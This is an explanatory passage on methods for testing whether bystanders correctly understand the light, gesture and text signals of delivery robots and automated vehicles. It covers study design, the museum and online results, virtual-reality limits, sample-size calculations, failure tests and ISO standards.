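Some participants should meet the same robot making the same movements with its signals off. Without this baseline, a researcher can't tell whether people understood the signals or just saw the robot slow down. Different people should see each version of the robot, because someone who has just heard "Turning left" can guess what a yellow light means a minute later.

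### What to measure

Kaß and colleagues test whether people can correctly predict an automated vehicle's next move. They blank the participant's view after the signal appears but before the vehicle's movement reveals the answer, then ask, "What will the automated vehicle do next?" Their target is at least 85% correct answers in every situation. On a pavement, the robot could signal and then halt while a researcher asks the nearest person the same question about the robot. Asking after the robot turns would be too late, because people tend to think they had expected whatever they then saw.

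Tests can measure how long bystanders take to decide what a signal means, because a correct answer is useful only if it leaves time to act. If a robot's lamp gives two seconds' notice, a pedestrian who takes three seconds to understand it correctly will be too late to act on it.

**Confidence.** Researchers should record how confident people are as well as whether they are correct, because the two don't always match, as with viewers of the robot Spot. The share of people who are both confident and wrong matters most, because they are the least likely to hesitate.

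**Behaviour.** Kaß and colleagues record how close people come to the vehicle and treat distances under a metre as dangerous. They also expect a good signal to help people pass the vehicle sooner, with less effort and less time spent looking at it. Those last results need careful interpretation, because people can move faster while paying less attention to other traffic, as they did with Sun and colleagues' fixed sign.

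Watching how bystanders behave can't replace asking them what the machine will do. A person who has misread a signal may still stop by luck, or the robot may avoid the collision itself, as it could in the hallway experiment.

### The same robot online and in a museum

Schreiter and colleagues showed people the same signals on video and in person. Their robot was a wheeled base with a strip of lights, and in half of the versions a small humanoid on top gave the signals. For the online study, they recruited 100 people at an industrial fair, in public places in Munich and on social media, and kept 97 after attention checks. Participants watched videos of 5 to 20 seconds and could replay them. For the second study, 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich watched the real robot, steered by remote control, in groups of 5 to 30.

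After each message, people chose from six options what the robot had communicated and rated how hard the message was to understand. The percentages below combine the answers from both settings.

| Message | Light strip | Humanoid | Correct with lights | Correct with humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | White, pulsing | Waves and says "Excuse me. I need assistance!" | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn left | Yellow, sweeping | Looks and points left, says "Turning left" | 33% | 77% |
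| Has an error | Red, pulsing | Shakes its head, crosses its arms and reports an error | 77% | 91% |

People understood the lights best when the colour already had a meaning, as red does for trouble on many machines. The humanoid's advantage was much larger for the turn and the request for attention, where the lights gave few clues to viewers who didn't know the code. The researchers conclude that lights are equally effective for errors, but the gap between 77% and 91% was statistically significant.

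Overall, people read 65% of the messages correctly online and 35% in the museum. Guessing among six options would give about 17%. Accuracy fell most for the light strip, although people read its steady green light for normal operation about equally well in both places. The 30-point drop from the screen to the museum was larger than the difference between the humanoid and the lights, which averaged 13 points (55% against 42%).

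People's correct answers nearly halved, but their average rating of how easy the messages were to understand fell only from 3.33 to 2.95 out of 5. A designer who had collected only ratings would have underestimated the problem.

Some of the drop may be because the two groups were different people. The museum visitors also saw each message only once and from different angles. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that noise and distraction contributed too, though they had screened off the area with boards to keep visitors' attention on the robot, told people that they were comparing ways for robots to communicate, and played a sound at the start and end of every message. People on a street would have none of this help and would probably do even worse.

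The 33% result for the yellow light gives reason to doubt the amber indicator suggested for the delivery robot, since both are modeled on car indicators. But the yellow light swept from left to right along a strip, against a green background, when the robot was about to turn left, so some viewers may have thought it pointed away from the turn. A lamp that flashes only on the side of the turn could work better, and a similar test would show whether it does.

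A fifth message shows how the list of answers can distort a result. The robot stopped in front of a forklift. When the humanoid on top pointed at the obstacle and asked people to clear it, 54% chose "error". Without the speech, 28% did. With a red light alone, 77% did, so the light appears to have worked better than the talking humanoid. But the list had no option for a blocked path, and someone who understood the request could reasonably have answered that the robot was trying to get attention. An open question avoids this problem, though someone then has to judge each answer without knowing which signal the person saw.

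### Why virtual reality gives clearer results

The gap that Tran and colleagues report between virtual-reality studies and physical trials has several likely causes, and not all of them count against virtual reality.

The simulation removes most of what could stop a person from seeing the signal. There is usually one car, in good light, and the participant's task is to watch it. On a street, people have to notice the signal before they can understand it. If 90% of those who look at a lamp understand it but only 40% of passers-by look, 36% of passers-by understand it, whereas a laboratory study would measure something close to 90%.

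Simulated cars also brake exactly the same way each time, so people's reactions vary less and a real effect is easier to detect. If reactions vary twice as much on the road, a researcher needs four times as many people to detect the same effect. A small road trial can therefore miss a real benefit, so a mixed result doesn't prove that the simulation was wrong.

The measures differ as well. Tran and colleagues note that laboratory studies often record reaction times and accuracy, while trials in real traffic often rely on ratings. Ratings are imprecise, as the museum visitors showed. But many simulations ask people only to press a button or take one step, which is easier than walking in front of a moving car. Participants who can't be hurt may also follow a signal more readily.

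Headset studies may also overstate how much a signal helps. If distance and braking are less clear in a headset than on a real road, people in the baseline condition, who see no signal, have less information than they would in real life.

Online and virtual-reality studies are a cheap way to rule out poor designs. The remaining designs need to be tested on a physical machine with people present, and the best of those need to be tested on a street.

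### How many people a test needs

The number depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the comparison in which people read Spot's lights correctly 58% of the time and its text 88% of the time. Each person sees one version and gives one answer. With p and q for the two shares and m for their average, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

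The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

1. The average m is 0.73, so the first part is 1.96 × 0.628, or 1.231.
2. The second part is 0.84 × 0.591, or 0.496.
3. The sum is 1.727, and its square is 2.98.
4. Dividing by 0.30², or 0.09, gives 33.1, so each group needs 34 people.

A study of 68 people can show which of two very different signals is clearer, but detecting smaller differences takes far more participants. Distinguishing the 82% for Spot's speech from the 88% for its text would take about 555 people in each group.

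Showing that a dangerous misreading is rare takes a different calculation. If people make the mistake with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, that chance has to be under 5% when p is exactly 0.001:

0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999), or about 2,995

The researcher therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a single dangerous misreading. If one occurs, the number rises to roughly 4,700.

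Many studies of vehicle signals have a few dozen participants. If none of 32 people misreads a signal dangerously, the researcher can rule out only rates above about 9%. Kaß and colleagues use a similar rule for behaviour, requiring all 20 participants to keep a safe distance. They acknowledge that passing this test supports only the conclusion that at least 85% of the population would keep a safe distance.

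If a fleet of robots signals to 10,000 people a day, a misreading rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10 dangerous misreadings a day, and a rate of 9% means 900. When nobody in a small study misreads a signal, a company can conclude only that the signal is clear enough to be worth trying, not that it is safe.

The 3,000 trials have to come from about 3,000 different people. Showing 100 trials to each of 30 people wouldn't work, because they would learn the signal after a few trials, and anyone who can't see the colour or read the language would make the same mistake every time.

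A good signal can also fail the test. If the true misreading rate were 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, a run of 3,000 trials would still contain at least one misreading about a quarter of the time.

### Wrong signals, missing signals and habit

People can understand a signal and still be hurt when it fails. Once the working signal has passed its test, one group should meet a robot whose lamp indicates left while it turns right, another a robot that signals a turn but drives straight on, and a third a robot that turns with its lamp off. The researcher should record what people do and whether they notice the fault.

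Kaß and colleagues add a case in which a Level 3 car hands control back to its driver during an encounter, and the pedestrian has to understand that the signal she just read no longer applies.

These tests are of little use on a first encounter, because people haven't had time to trust the signal. One group should meet the working robot perhaps twenty times over several days, then once with the lamp dark. Researchers can compare their reactions with those of people who have only met the robot without a lamp. If the experienced group walks into the robot's path more often, they have learned from the signal that a dark lamp means no turn, and they are worse off when it fails than if the robot had never had one.

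Researchers can test each person with a failed lamp only once, because anyone who has seen it fail will be warier afterwards. The robot should be simulated, or slow with an operator ready to stop it. At the end, researchers should tell participants what went wrong, so that nobody leaves trusting a signal they now misunderstand.

### Scores and standards

Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon propose a questionnaire to compare signals without a new experiment each time. It gives up to 10 points each for ease of standardisation, cost, accessibility, ease of understanding, range of messages, position on the vehicle, and readability. Movement alone scored highest, with 50.3% of the possible total, ahead of a text display (46.2%), front brake lights (45.5%), a smiling display (45.0%) and a sweeping light (41.4%).

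Whether people understand the signal barely affected this ranking. The understanding category has eight questions, covering groups such as children, older people and cyclists. Only one had data, from a virtual-reality experiment with adults with an average age of 25. The experiment measured how much of the time people felt safe to cross, which ranged from 65% without a signal to 79% with the sweeping light. It did not test whether they could say what the car would do. Because the other seven questions scored zero, all five designs scored below 1 out of 10, and only 0.18 points separated the best from the worst. On position, movement alone beat every other design by 3.33 points, because the whole side of a car shows how it is moving.

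The questionnaire is more useful for showing what still needs testing. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon found too little data on how quickly people other than young adults learn a signal, and on whether people can read a signal in rain, at night, from far away or from an angle.

ISO's guidance also contains little on testing. The 2025 document, a publicly available specification rather than a full international standard, covers cars, lorries and buses built only to drive themselves. It includes sections on what road users should perceive, understand and do, and on how easily they can learn a signal, but its clause on evaluation takes up less than one page. In ISO's *Ergonomic aspects of external visual communication from automated vehicles* (2018), experts recommended that the industry share a small number of distinct signals that people can learn.

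A separate ISO document, *Methods for evaluating other road user behavior*, would deal with testing directly, but Tran and colleagues still list it as a project, registered in 2021. They also list ISO 4448, a series of drafts on pavement robots from 2022. Until these are ready, companies can choose their own tests and pass marks.

### After deployment

Little evidence comes from real streets or long-term studies. Only 13 of the publications in Tran and colleagues' review examine familiarity, novelty or repeated exposure, and 10 deal with automated vehicles already on the road or in on-road tests. The months-long airport trial of front brake lights did not test what passers-by understood.

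Familiarity could make a signal easier to understand, as well as make people careless. The 2025 ISO document recounts that early cars in Europe signaled a turn with an arm that swung out from the side. In 1952 researchers found that these arms produced shorter reaction times at night, but by 1965 almost all new cars had flashing lamps, which drivers everywhere now understand. A first-day test can't show how well people will understand a signal once it is common, and a company can't assume that its own signal will become common.

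A company with robots on the street can collect evidence that small studies can't. It could randomise the lamps from day to day, as in the test proposed for marker lamps, as long as the robots are equally safe both ways. Fifty robots that each turn near 20 people a day would produce 3,000 encounters in three days. Video would show who stepped into a robot's path but not what they were thinking, so researchers would also have to interview some passers-by. The people on the video never agreed to take part, so the company should blur faces and delete the footage once someone has coded it.

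The company should repeat the test after some months, when residents have met the robots many times, and whenever the signal changes. It should also retest when a competitor's robots arrive in the same streets, because people who have learned that one company's flashing amber lamp means a turn may meet another company's robot that flashes amber when it has broken down.
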